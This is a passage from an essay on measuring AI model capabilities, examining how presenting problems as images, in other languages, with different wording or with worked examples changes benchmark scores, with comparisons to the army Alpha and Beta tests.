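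An AI model that scores 80% on a set of text problems and 60% on a set of image problems is not necessarily worse with images, because the image problems may be harder. An evaluator could use results from models that have taken both sets to convert scores between them, but the conversion might fail for a model built or trained differently, as the army's tables could fail for an immigrant. Comparing a model's score with human norms raises the same difficulty. An employer can learn something from a person's score in the top tenth of test takers because other people with that score have gone on to do certain kinds of work well. A model can reach the same score without being able to do that work, perhaps by recalling similar questions from its training data.

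## The same problem given to AI models as text and as images

Pictures made problems easier for recruits who could not read, but they often make problems harder for AI models that learned mostly from text. The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test of AI reasoning, show this reversal. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few small grids of colored cells before and after some change, works out the rule behind the change, and applies it to a new grid. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) print one of these puzzles twice in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, first as colored squares and then as lists of digits, with one digit for each color. They point out that people find the digits far harder.

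An evaluator who copied the Beta by replacing text with pictures would therefore add an access demand for many models. The useful part of the army's idea is giving test-takers a second way to reach the task. If a model fails a problem in one format but genuinely solves it in another, it did not fail simply because it lacked the capability. This inference holds only if both versions pose the same problem. The Alpha and the Beta posed different problems, but a grid of digits and the same grid in color come close to posing the same one.

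### How a grid reaches the model

A language model receives text as *tokens*, short chunks of characters that the software converts into numbers. When a grid is written as digits separated by commas, each cell usually has its own place in the sequence, and the model receives the cell's exact value.

An image goes through more steps than text before the language model can use it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, describe how the system cuts the image into patches, a vision encoder turns the patches into numbers, and a component called a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. The patch edges need not line up with the cell edges, so one patch may contain half a yellow cell and half a black one, and the model has to work out the number of cells in a row from many such patches. In network diagrams, Tang and colleagues found severe errors where a patch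 edge fell near the crossing of two lines.

The digits have a drawback too. In a grid ten cells wide, a vertical line becomes the same digit in every tenth position, which a person would hardly notice. The digits also give the colors an order that they don't have in the picture. If blue is 1 and yellow is 4, a model can rank yellow above blue.

### ConceptARC puzzles in digits and in color

*ConceptARC* is a set of 480 fairly simple ARC-style puzzles built around ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below." An early comparison, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), found that a version of GPT-4 that accepted images did substantially worse on such puzzles than the text-only version.

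*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three stronger models, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model was given all 480 puzzles both as digits and as pictures, and had to state the rule in words and produce the finished grid. In some runs it could also write and run Python programs. The table shows the percentage of grids each model got exactly right.

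| Model | Digits | Pictures | Digits, with Python | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |

People who worked from pictures got 73% right. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than that when it was given the puzzles as digits, but an evaluator who had only its picture scores would conclude that it could hardly do them at all.

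Giving the models Python did not improve scores on the digits but raised o3's score on the pictures about fivefold. The models often used Python to run image-analysis software, which could measure the grid for them. This suggests that much of o3's trouble was in reading the picture.

The models had to answer in digits whether they got digits or a picture, so a model that got a picture also had to turn colors into digits. In the earlier formula, the pictures probably lowered *w*, the chance of getting a worked-out answer onto the page, as well as *t*, the chance of taking in the item. People drew their answers in an editing tool, and some of the rules they wrote mention its copy button. That button would have helped a lot on the "clean up" puzzles, where most of the grid stays the same. People got 89% of these right, while o3 with Python got 47% from digits and 23% from pictures. On the counting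 puzzles, which often need only a short row or column as an answer, o3 got 53% from pictures, not far below people's 61%.

The models' written rules are a second measure that depends less on drawing the grid. Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended. With the puzzles shown as images and Python available, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of them but got only 29.2% of the grids right. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The researchers found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or color, in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

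Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it gave. The two matched more than 90% of the time, whether or not the grid was correct. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models reached their answers, though a model could still have found the grid one way and described a different way of finding it.

### A score that is too low and a score that is too high

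In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver sees a row of colors and must return the color in the middle. Given the colors as digits, o3 stated that rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the numbers that appeared least often and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fit all the examples and produced the right answer.

For example, suppose the colors in a row are blue, yellow and magenta, which the digit version writes as 1, 4 and 6. The middle number, 4, is also the second smallest, so a model that sorts the numbers and picks the second smallest gets full credit without looking for the middle. If the row were 6, 1, 4, the right answer would be 1, but sorting would still give 4.

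Now suppose the model gets the original row as a picture. It correctly selects the middle color but mistakes yellow for orange and writes 7.

| Version | What the model does | Answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: 1, 4, 6 | Takes the second-smallest number | 4 | Full |
| Picture: blue, yellow, magenta | Takes the middle color but misreads it | 7 | None |

The score from digits overstates the model's ability, while the score from the picture understates it. Anyone who trusted the digit score because the model reads digits so well would give the model credit for using the wrong rule.

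Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and the second smallest is in the middle in two of them. If the numbers were in random order, the shortcut would fit one example by luck a third of the time, and three examples only once in 27. It can still work in a real test because each puzzle has few examples and the designer may happen to choose colors whose codes are in an order that fits the shortcut.

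Beger and colleagues found such cases often. About 27% of the correct grids that o3 and Gemini produced from digits came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. The researchers put the figure for people at about 7%, but they could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. Their published counts give about 10% among the rules they could classify. If a grid counts only when the intended rule comes with it, o3's score with Python falls from 75.6% to about 55%. That is below people's score, which falls from 73% to about 66%, assuming that the unclassified rules were like the rest.

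This comparison is a little unfair to the models. People saw colors, so they had no numbers to sort, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with digits. The comparison also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Claude's rule fit the examples, so it was a poor answer only if the aim was to find a rule that would also work for new rows.

In a small follow-up, the same team tested GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "?". Its scores on two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was overfitted to the digits in training and that the usual scores are therefore too high. But punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, since it may not divide into tokens as neatly as digits do, in which case the symbol scores would be too low. Keeping the digits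 but changing which color each one represents would help separate these explanations, because the input would be just as readable but the numerical order of the colors would change.

Testing a rule on more grids is another way to catch a shortcut. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to several open-weight models, with every grid written as digits. Because the puzzles were new, the models could not have seen the answers in training, a concern with the original set, which has been public since 2023. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

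The stricter score is also an imperfect measure of how many rules a model has identified. A solver that always had the right rule but made a mistake in one grid out of twenty would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The ten-grid score therefore penalizes occasional copying mistakes, whereas the single-grid score credits rules that work only sometimes.

### Chess boards, molecules and sheet music

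ConceptARC covers only one kind of puzzle. To compare text and images more widely, Tang and colleagues used fields that already have two ways of writing the same thing. A chess position can be a picture of the board or a line of letters and digits. A molecule can be a diagram or a string of characters, music can be written in staff notation or plain letters, and a network can be a drawing of dots and lines or a table of 0s and 1s. They prepared 3,200 multiple-choice questions in both forms and gave them to 21 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of these models. Random guessing would get about 25%.

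| | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| Networks | 79.1 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 39.4 |
| All | 80.4 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 57.8 |

In chess, GPT-5 did slightly better with the picture than with text, as did at least a dozen of the 21 models. Text is therefore not always the more accessible format, even for a language model. Tang and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the text is split into tokens. Chess notation writes two neighboring pawns as "PP," which a model may treat as a single token. But when they forced one model to take each piece separately, its score went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They may be right in suggesting that separating the pieces helped and the unfamiliar split hurt by about the same amount, but the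 experiment doesn't show it.

GPT-5 gave the same answer to both versions of a question 62.7% of the time. Two unrelated solvers, one with its text score and the other with its image score, would agree about 53% of the time by chance. So GPT-5 often failed different questions in the two formats, and it answered some correctly as images but not as text. Adding 17 points to an image score therefore can't correct for the format.

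GPT-5 answered 99.9% of the questions correctly when it got both the table and the drawing of a network. The table alone already described the whole network, so something about the text version must have been limiting the model's performance, and adding the drawing helped. Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower with both (93.6%) than with the table alone (97.4%).

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) used a method that works outside specialist notations. It took questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with pictures of those things. All 42 models did worse on the versions with pictures, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 series. The loss ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for an older open model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,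 lost 10.1 points on average, while the other models lost 25.5.

Two further tests narrowed down the cause. Adding blank white images to the ordinary text changed scores by no more than a point, so the extra length of the input did not cause the drop. Replacing each word with a picture of the printed word lowered scores much less than replacing it with a picture of the thing it named. Most of the drop therefore came from difficulty recognizing what the pictures showed.

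Unclear pictures may account for some of that loss. Two people shown a sample of the pictures correctly identified what they represented about 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The average question had 4.6 pictures, so if a person recognized each one 90% of the time, the chance of recognizing them all would be about 0.9^4.6, or 62%. The rest of the question would often make up for an unclear picture, but we would need people's scores on both versions to know how much of the gap is specific to the models.

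Hua and colleagues also compared their results with Tang's for eight models evaluated on both tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, but a model's gap between text and images on one test was almost unrelated to its gap on the other (a correlation of −0.03). Eight models are too few to be conclusive, but a model that handles pictures of everyday objects well may not handle pictures of molecules as well.

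### When the model reads the picture but still does worse

A model can score lower on a problem presented as an image even when it has no trouble seeing the image. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers turned the text of 500 mathematics problems into images with the same words. Every model they tested did worse on the images than on the text.

Poor reading could explain this, but *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) identifies another cause. Models that got a problem as an image wrote much shorter answers and often skipped the step-by-step working they did for the same problem in text. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a model on its own worked solutions to text problems, paired with images of those problems. The model already had the ability but did not use it when the problem came as an image. In the formula, this is a fall in *c*, the chance of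 solving a problem one has understood, so treating *c* as fixed would wrongly attribute the whole gap to misreading.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate perception from reasoning by solving ARC-style puzzles in two steps. A model first described each image in words without access to the others, so it could not work out the puzzle's rule at that stage. A model then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions, which worked significantly better than solving it directly from the images. When a stronger model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one solved the puzzles, the pair came close to the stronger model's own score, which is good evidence that the weaker model's main problem was perception.

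They also read through the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. That figure probably overstates how many failures better perception would fix, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and perception is the first step. If a model misread a grid and would also have failed to find the rule, they counted the failure as one of perception.

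### Intelligence tests with words and with pictures

In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on a set of human IQ tests from 1996, the kind of test that descends from the Alpha and the Beta. The set had verbal, numerical and visual sections. The best models scored about 125 on the text questions and 103 on the visual ones, on a scale where the average person scores 100. GPT-4, now an old model, got 79% of the verbal questions right and 53% of the numerical ones.

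This gap of 22 points is weaker evidence about the effect of format than the ConceptARC results, because the two sections had different questions. Completing a word analogy and mentally rotating a shape may require different abilities, and the IQ scale makes scores on the two sections comparable only for people.

Every model scored zero on one of the visual tasks, counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern. As with the army's zeros, the score alone cannot show whether the models failed to see the shapes, lost count or misunderstood what they had to count. No model got more than 20% on puzzles that required finding a missing number, so the results do not show good reasoning held back only by poor vision.

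### Questions that are easy for people

The newest models do much better on simple pictures, but they still make mistakes that people seldom make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

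The fall is close to what occasional, unrelated errors would produce. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97^4). If the models had failed the same few families every time, their consistency score would have stayed near 97%. The five best models also solved every family at least once in four tries, so, unlike an illiterate recruit taking the Alpha, they did not face a barrier that stopped them every time.

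Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. This figure is more informative than it would be on a hard test because the questions are so easy. Anyone who can see the mugs can count them, so a wrong answer mostly reflects a failure to see them, just as a blank next to "60 guns and 5 guns" mostly reflected a failure to read the question. Longer reasoning also helped the models far less on visual questions than on text.

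But 73% is a share of the errors, so it depends partly on how many of the questions tested vision and on how Kelly and colleagues chose them. They included an original question only if at least one of five models failed it in a trial and the failure looked absurd. The exam is therefore a poor guide to how often models misread pictures in general.

A picture test can also give scores that are too high. If a question about a photograph has an obvious answer, a model may guess it from the words alone. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people but hard to answer from the text or from general knowledge. Current models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

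Some errors persist when the model tries again. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers 522 tasks that ask what people would infer from a scene at a glance. The 24 models failed about two-thirds of their first attempts. The researchers attributed 53% of these failures to perception, 41% to wrong conclusions about something not directly visible, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a task in which models must judge from a photograph whether two more white books would fit on library shelves. The gaps are wide enough, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered wrongly on all three attempts. Asking again with the widths of the gaps and books written out would help to show whether the models had trouble with the reasoning or only with the photograph.

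## The language and wording of questions put to AI models

A model given a mathematics problem in Swahili is much like a Polish recruit given one in English. It may be able to solve the problem but not understand the question. In that case it has too little *language access*, the degree to which a test-taker can understand the language of a task and answer in the language it requires. The model receives the question as ordinary text, so poor vision cannot be the cause. The usual explanation is that models learn from far more text in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Researchers call languages with little available text *low-resource*.

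### How large the gap is now

For the strongest models, the gap between English and other languages on multiple-choice tests has become small. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on Global MMLU, a version of the general-knowledge test MMLU in 42 languages. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. The figures for the 2025 model in the first row come from an earlier version of the table, which used a different human translation of MMLU.

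| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Expressing a score as a percentage of the English score makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a model that understood nothing would still guess a quarter of four-choice questions correctly. Suppose Haiku 5.5 scored 88% in English. Its Yoruba score would then be about 77%, which is 87% of its English score. Correcting both scores for guessing lowers that figure to about 82%. Fable 5.2's remaining gap is so small that the handling of missing answers also matters. Anthropic leaves out questions that safety filters blocked or the model did not answer. These make up as much as 1.7% of the total, which is about the size of Fable's gap in Yoruba.

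*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used professional translators to put existing tests into Southeast Asian languages. On school mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% in English and averaged 96.4% across eight lower-resource languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 98.8% to 95.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, fell from 93.2% to 36.2%. In these runs the models had to reason in the language of the question, which may have widened the gap, since the paper found that models generally reasoned better when they could do so in English.

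Longer tasks still show a wide gap between English and other languages, even widely spoken ones. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that used simulated apps, such as email and calendars, to carry out a user's request. They translated the requests and the apps' contents into ten languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and 73.6% on average in the other languages. The seven agents tested scored between 8.8 and 18.4 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English.

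### Giving the model the question in English as well

A low score in Swahili could mean that the model misunderstood the question or that it understood the question but reasoned badly. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, separated these causes by helping the model only with understanding. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 125 fairly easy mathematics problems in each of ten languages. In one condition, they also began the model's reasoning with a statement that it understood the question as follows, and then gave the original English text. In another, they used GPT-4.1's English translation instead.

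| What the model received | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 96.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| The question and a machine translation | 96.0 | 85.3 | 80.5 |
| The question and the original English | 95.2 | 88.0 | 87.7 |

The model scored 29.3% on the arithmetic problems in Swahili. In one problem, it wrote "This is confusing" and then ignored the condition that one orange was bad. Adding the English text tripled its score. In the earlier formula, this is mostly a rise in *t*, the chance of understanding the question, while *c*, the chance of solving it, changed little. Someone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic in Swahili.

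Kang and colleagues also checked whether the model found the right answer in its reasoning but lost it when writing the final response. Taking the answer from the reasoning raised the Swahili score from 29.3% to 31.7%. Doing this and supplying the English text raised it to 90.1%. The gap of 67.2 points between English and Swahili can then be divided up:

- Supplying the English added 58.7 points on its own and 58.4 on top of the other change. The average, about 58.6 points, is 87% of the gap.
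- Taking the answer from the reasoning added 2.4 points on its own and 2.1 on top of the English. The average, about 2.3 points, is 3%.
- The remaining 6.4 points, or 10%, they attributed to reasoning.

The last figure is the remainder, so it includes anything else that the English text did not fix. An English sentence at the start also makes a model more likely to reason in English, which could account for some of the first figure. But the model already reasoned mostly in English, so this can't explain much of the improvement.

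The result also held for harder problems. On a set that included competition mathematics, the Swahili score rose from 28.8% to 50.4% with the English text, compared with 53.9% in English. If the model had understood Swahili well but reasoned worse after reading it, the English text should have helped less. On a short version of *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a test of knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages, the Swahili score rose from 53.6% to 73.5%, close to the English score of 77.0%.

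Another way to separate the two steps is to keep the question in its original language and tell the model to reason in English. The model no longer has to reason in Swahili, but it must still understand the Swahili question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) examined the wrong answers that models gave when reasoning in English. In low-resource languages, 77% came from mistranslating the question, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. These shares are approximate because an older model, GPT-4o mini, classified the causes of the errors.

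*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 27 models and 18 less-supported languages, and found little improvement from either. This seems to contradict Kang's result, but the experiments differed in two ways. *PluraMath* used a machine translation system to put the problems back into English or another major language, so translation errors could cancel part of the benefit. It also limited each answer to 2,000 tokens, while Kang and colleagues allowed more than 32,000. Human reviewers found that models in every group of languages often ran out of space before finishing, in which case understanding the question better would help them little.

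Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that these tests mostly measure mathematics and factual knowledge. They classified the errors that a much larger Qwen model made on translated competition problems in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, every error was in reasoning rather than understanding.

I think both findings can be right. A small model reading Swahili has much more trouble with the language than a large one reading French. The two studies also explained different things, one the *gap* between languages and the other all the *errors*. Suppose a model fails 20 math problems in English, and in Thai it fails the same 20 plus two that it misread. About 91% of its Thai errors are mathematical, but language explains the whole gap.

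Skorobogat and colleagues instead had models translate a passage out of English, sometimes through several languages, and back, then compared the result with the original. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 with widely spoken languages and below 50 with low-resource ones. A score under 80 means a person should check the translation. A model can therefore understand a language well enough to pick an answer but still write badly in it. Writing ability matters more for a user who needs a letter in that language.

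### When the translation is wrong

In one of the agent tasks, the English request concerned calendar events whose *titles* began with "Research," but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words for job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded three times out of three in both English and Indonesian, and never in Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. A Spanish-speaking secretary given the same wording would probably have failed too.

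Caciolai and colleagues sorted Claude's failures by cause and attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the program that checked the answers. Five people reviewed a sample of 140 failures and agreed with the automatic label for 128 of them.

The 55% does not apply to the fall from 82.7% to 73.6%. Those scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so only tasks that Claude failed all three times could lower them. The model was the main cause of failure on tasks that it solved on some attempts but not others. On tasks that it could solve in English but failed every time in another language, translation errors caused 59% of the failures and the model caused 33%. So translation errors probably explain more than a third of the nine-point fall.

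*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tests models on 25 questions from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, in 43 languages. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6% on the official human translations and 97.4% on machine translations, while GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7% and 96.1%. These results suggest that machine translation is adequate for languages with good translation software, but they are little evidence about the smallest languages. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) reports difficulty translating MMLU into Giriama, a Kenyan language that lacks established words for terms such as "neurotransmitters" and "Pauli exclusion principle." A translator has to invent a phrase or keep the English, and that choice may affect the model's score.

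### When the question is American

The Alpha's information test included questions about which product an American slogan advertised and which company made a certain car. Even a perfect translation would not have given an Italian recruit this knowledge. Translated AI tests contain similar questions. *Global MMLU* (2024) labels questions that require cultural, geographical or dialect-specific knowledge, and warns that translated tests overemphasize Western knowledge. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of culturally sensitive questions in Global MMLU at 27.8%.

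American content lowered the scores of immigrant recruits who had not grown up with it, but it may raise a model's scores. A model is trained on a great deal of text about America, so a question about American law may be easier for it than one about Swedish law, even when both are in Swedish. An American test translated into Swedish would then overstate how useful the model is in Sweden. Messick's term for this kind of advantage is irrelevant easiness, as opposed to the irrelevant difficulty that the recruits faced.

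Thellmann and colleagues compared machine-translated MMLU with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 open models. The translated test ranked the models much as school-type exams did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.89. At that correlation, two tests would put a random pair of models in the same order about 95% of the time. The correlation with a test of facts about Sweden was 0.51, which means agreement on about 76% of pairs. That test was also the only one without answer choices, so its format may explain part of the difference.

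Translating into English does not supply missing local knowledge either. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about African cultures, and the model scored 78.7% in English and 76.3% in African languages. On a translated version of MMLU, it scored 94.0% in English and 83.5% in the African languages. The gap between languages was smaller on the cultural questions (2.4 points, compared with 10.5 on MMLU), but the model's English score on them was about 15 points lower. More of its trouble with the cultural questions seems to have come from knowledge than from language.

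An assistant meant to serve Nigerian customers needs to know about local sports and food, so that knowledge is part of the capability being tested. A researcher testing only arithmetic should replace an unfamiliar sport or food in a word problem with a familiar one.

### Separators, capital letters and paraphrases

Models can also have trouble with unfamiliar wording or layout in English. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that scores could vary widely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes their method and later studies of rewording, including one in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores on the best and worst prompts differed by about 45 percentage points.

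Some of this sensitivity came from how evaluators scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models, including the 2025 models GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, when a program chose its answer by comparing the probabilities of the options. When another model graded its written answers, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The paper gives the range of these graded scores as 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation across 12 templates. The range was probably 1.7 points.

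For GPT-4.1 mini, the standard deviation on the same questions was also about 0.5 points. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human reviewers checked its answers to 50 mathematics problems under all 12 templates. The answers were always right or always wrong for 68% of the problems, while for the other 32% the result depended on the template. Some changes helped and others hurt, so they largely canceled out. Even the strongest models of late 2026 were also inconsistent on repeats and variants of the easy questions from Kelly and colleagues.

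### Telling an access demand from random variation

An access demand consistently lowers scores, while random variation raises some and lowers others, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart using a single prompt. Suppose an evaluator words the same problem five ways in English and five ways in Swahili, and gives each version to two models ten times. The invented table below shows how many of each model's ten answers to each version are correct.

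| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, English | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Model X, Swahili | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Model Y, Swahili | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Model Y does as well in Swahili as in English, except with the second wording, which may contain a translation error. Model X does badly with all five wordings. A model that is right 30% of the time will typically score within about 1.4 of three out of ten by chance. Model X's scores vary no more than that, so its low average is systematic. If the evaluator had used only the second wording, both models would have seemed unable to solve the problem in Swahili.

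The same reasoning applies to a whole test. Suppose changing the wording typically moves a model's total score by 4 points in either direction. With one wording in each language, the difference between the languages has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so a gap of 9 points could easily be due to chance. With ten independent wordings in each language, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points, and a 9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

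Some effects of wording are systematic. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested hundreds of thousands of prompt variations on 120 tasks and found that some kinds of change, such as altering word forms, significantly improved many models' results. Evaluators should therefore vary the wording in several ways, because five paraphrases in the same stiff style could all cause the same difficulty. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) used three paraphrases and asked both which of two things was larger and which was smaller. A model that always picks the more famous one would get one version right and the other wrong.

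Translations need the same care. If one translator writes all five Swahili versions, the same mistranslated word may appear in each, and the failures will look systematic. This is less likely if different people translate them independently. Even then, the evaluator has to supply the English text, as Kang and colleagues did, to find out whether model X misunderstood the question or reasoned badly.

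Repeating a question in the same wording does little to reveal a bad translation. Sapenov and Savelka asked each PISA question five times in each language. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest in Greek, at 88.0%, and Greek also tied for GPT-5.1's lowest score, at 90.4%. Claude's 15 wrong answers out of 125 could have come from three questions that it missed every time. More repetitions would not show whether those questions were badly translated, but a Greek speaker could check them in a few minutes.

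## Demonstrations, missing instructions and answer formats in AI tests

Before having recruits continue a pattern, the Beta's examiners continued one on the blackboard. AI evaluators do something similar with *few-shot prompting*, putting a few worked examples before the question. For the Alpha's synonym test, a few-shot prompt might contain "wet, dry: opposite" and "large, big: same," followed by "abstruse, recondite:" for the model to complete. Even without instructions, a model can infer that it should write "same" or "opposite." In the formula, the examples raise *i*, the chance that the taker learns what to do. Evaluators call a prompt without examples *zero-shot*.

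### People with training and models without it

In the sentence "The keys that the guard near the doors carries are heavy," "carries" agrees with "guard" and "are" agrees with "keys," although "doors" is the closest noun to both verbs. Researchers had tested people and language models on nested sentences like this one and found that the models chose the right verb forms less reliably. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) pointed out that the comparison was uneven, because the people had received instructions and training before the test, while the models were given the sentences without either.

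Lampinen gave a large language model a short prompt with a few example sentences, much less than the people had received in training. The model then did better than the people had, and it also handled sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiments. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human results suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first, so they too may have needed practice.

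The model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, dates from 2022. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow written instructions, and examples can now hurt performance. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that putting examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) consistently lowered the scores of its reasoning model R1, and advised users to describe the problem and the answer format instead. An evaluator who adds examples to every prompt may therefore underrate some models.

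A model may also have learned a test's format in training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles written as digits. The prompt did not mention ARC or say which color each digit stood for, yet in its reasoning the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. Comparing the prompt with the instructions that people received would not reveal this earlier practice.

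### Showing the task or teaching the skill

Worked examples might teach a model the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Someone who sees several nested sentences with the right verbs could pick up the rule from them. Giving the model examples made Lampinen's comparison with people fairer, because the people had seen examples too, and more of them. But the resulting score does not establish what the model could do beforehand, and a company whose customers will type their questions without examples needs to know the zero-shot score.

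The Beta has the same difficulty. The examiner's pointer movements in the X-O demonstration showed a recruit where to write, but they also gave him a hint about how to find the pattern.

An evaluator can separate the two effects with examples that show the answer format but not how to solve the problem. For the nested sentences, simple examples such as "The guard carries the keys" could show the model that it must choose a verb form, without showing it any nesting. The table below gives invented scores for two models, as the percentage of nested sentences each gets right. Guessing would score 50%.

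| Examples in the prompt | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Simple sentences | 86 | 54 |
| Nested sentences | 90 | 90 |

Model P could already handle nesting and only needed to know what the task was. Model Q improved only after seeing nested sentences. It may have learned the grammar from them or found a shortcut, such as making the last verb agree with the first noun. Testing it on sentences structured differently from the examples would help show which.

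Another control keeps the examples but makes their answers random. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested this with 12 models on classification and multiple-choice tasks, and scores barely fell. The examples cannot have taught those models the right answers, so they must have helped mainly by showing the kind of question and the possible answers. The models were of GPT-3's generation, though, and newer ones may be more affected by the answers in the examples.

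### What people learn before they start

Many researchers compare models' scores on ARC puzzles with human scores, which come from people who had some preparation. Participants in *H-ARC* (2024) read instructions, watched an animated tutorial, and solved the puzzle it had shown them. They then took a comprehension quiz, with as many attempts as they needed, and could reopen the instructions at any time. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), people first did two very simple puzzles with unlimited attempts, and the researchers used other easy puzzles to exclude those who weren't trying. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a shorter preparation, which consisted of a survey and a tutorial on the interface.

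Most of this tutorial taught people how to use an editing tool, so giving it word for word to a model that answers in text would be pointless. It would be fairer to give people and models enough help to understand the task and enter an answer, but no help with the solution. By that standard, the quiz is the most useful part of H-ARC's procedure, because it checked that people had understood the task before their scores counted, and models usually get no such check.

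### Games without rules

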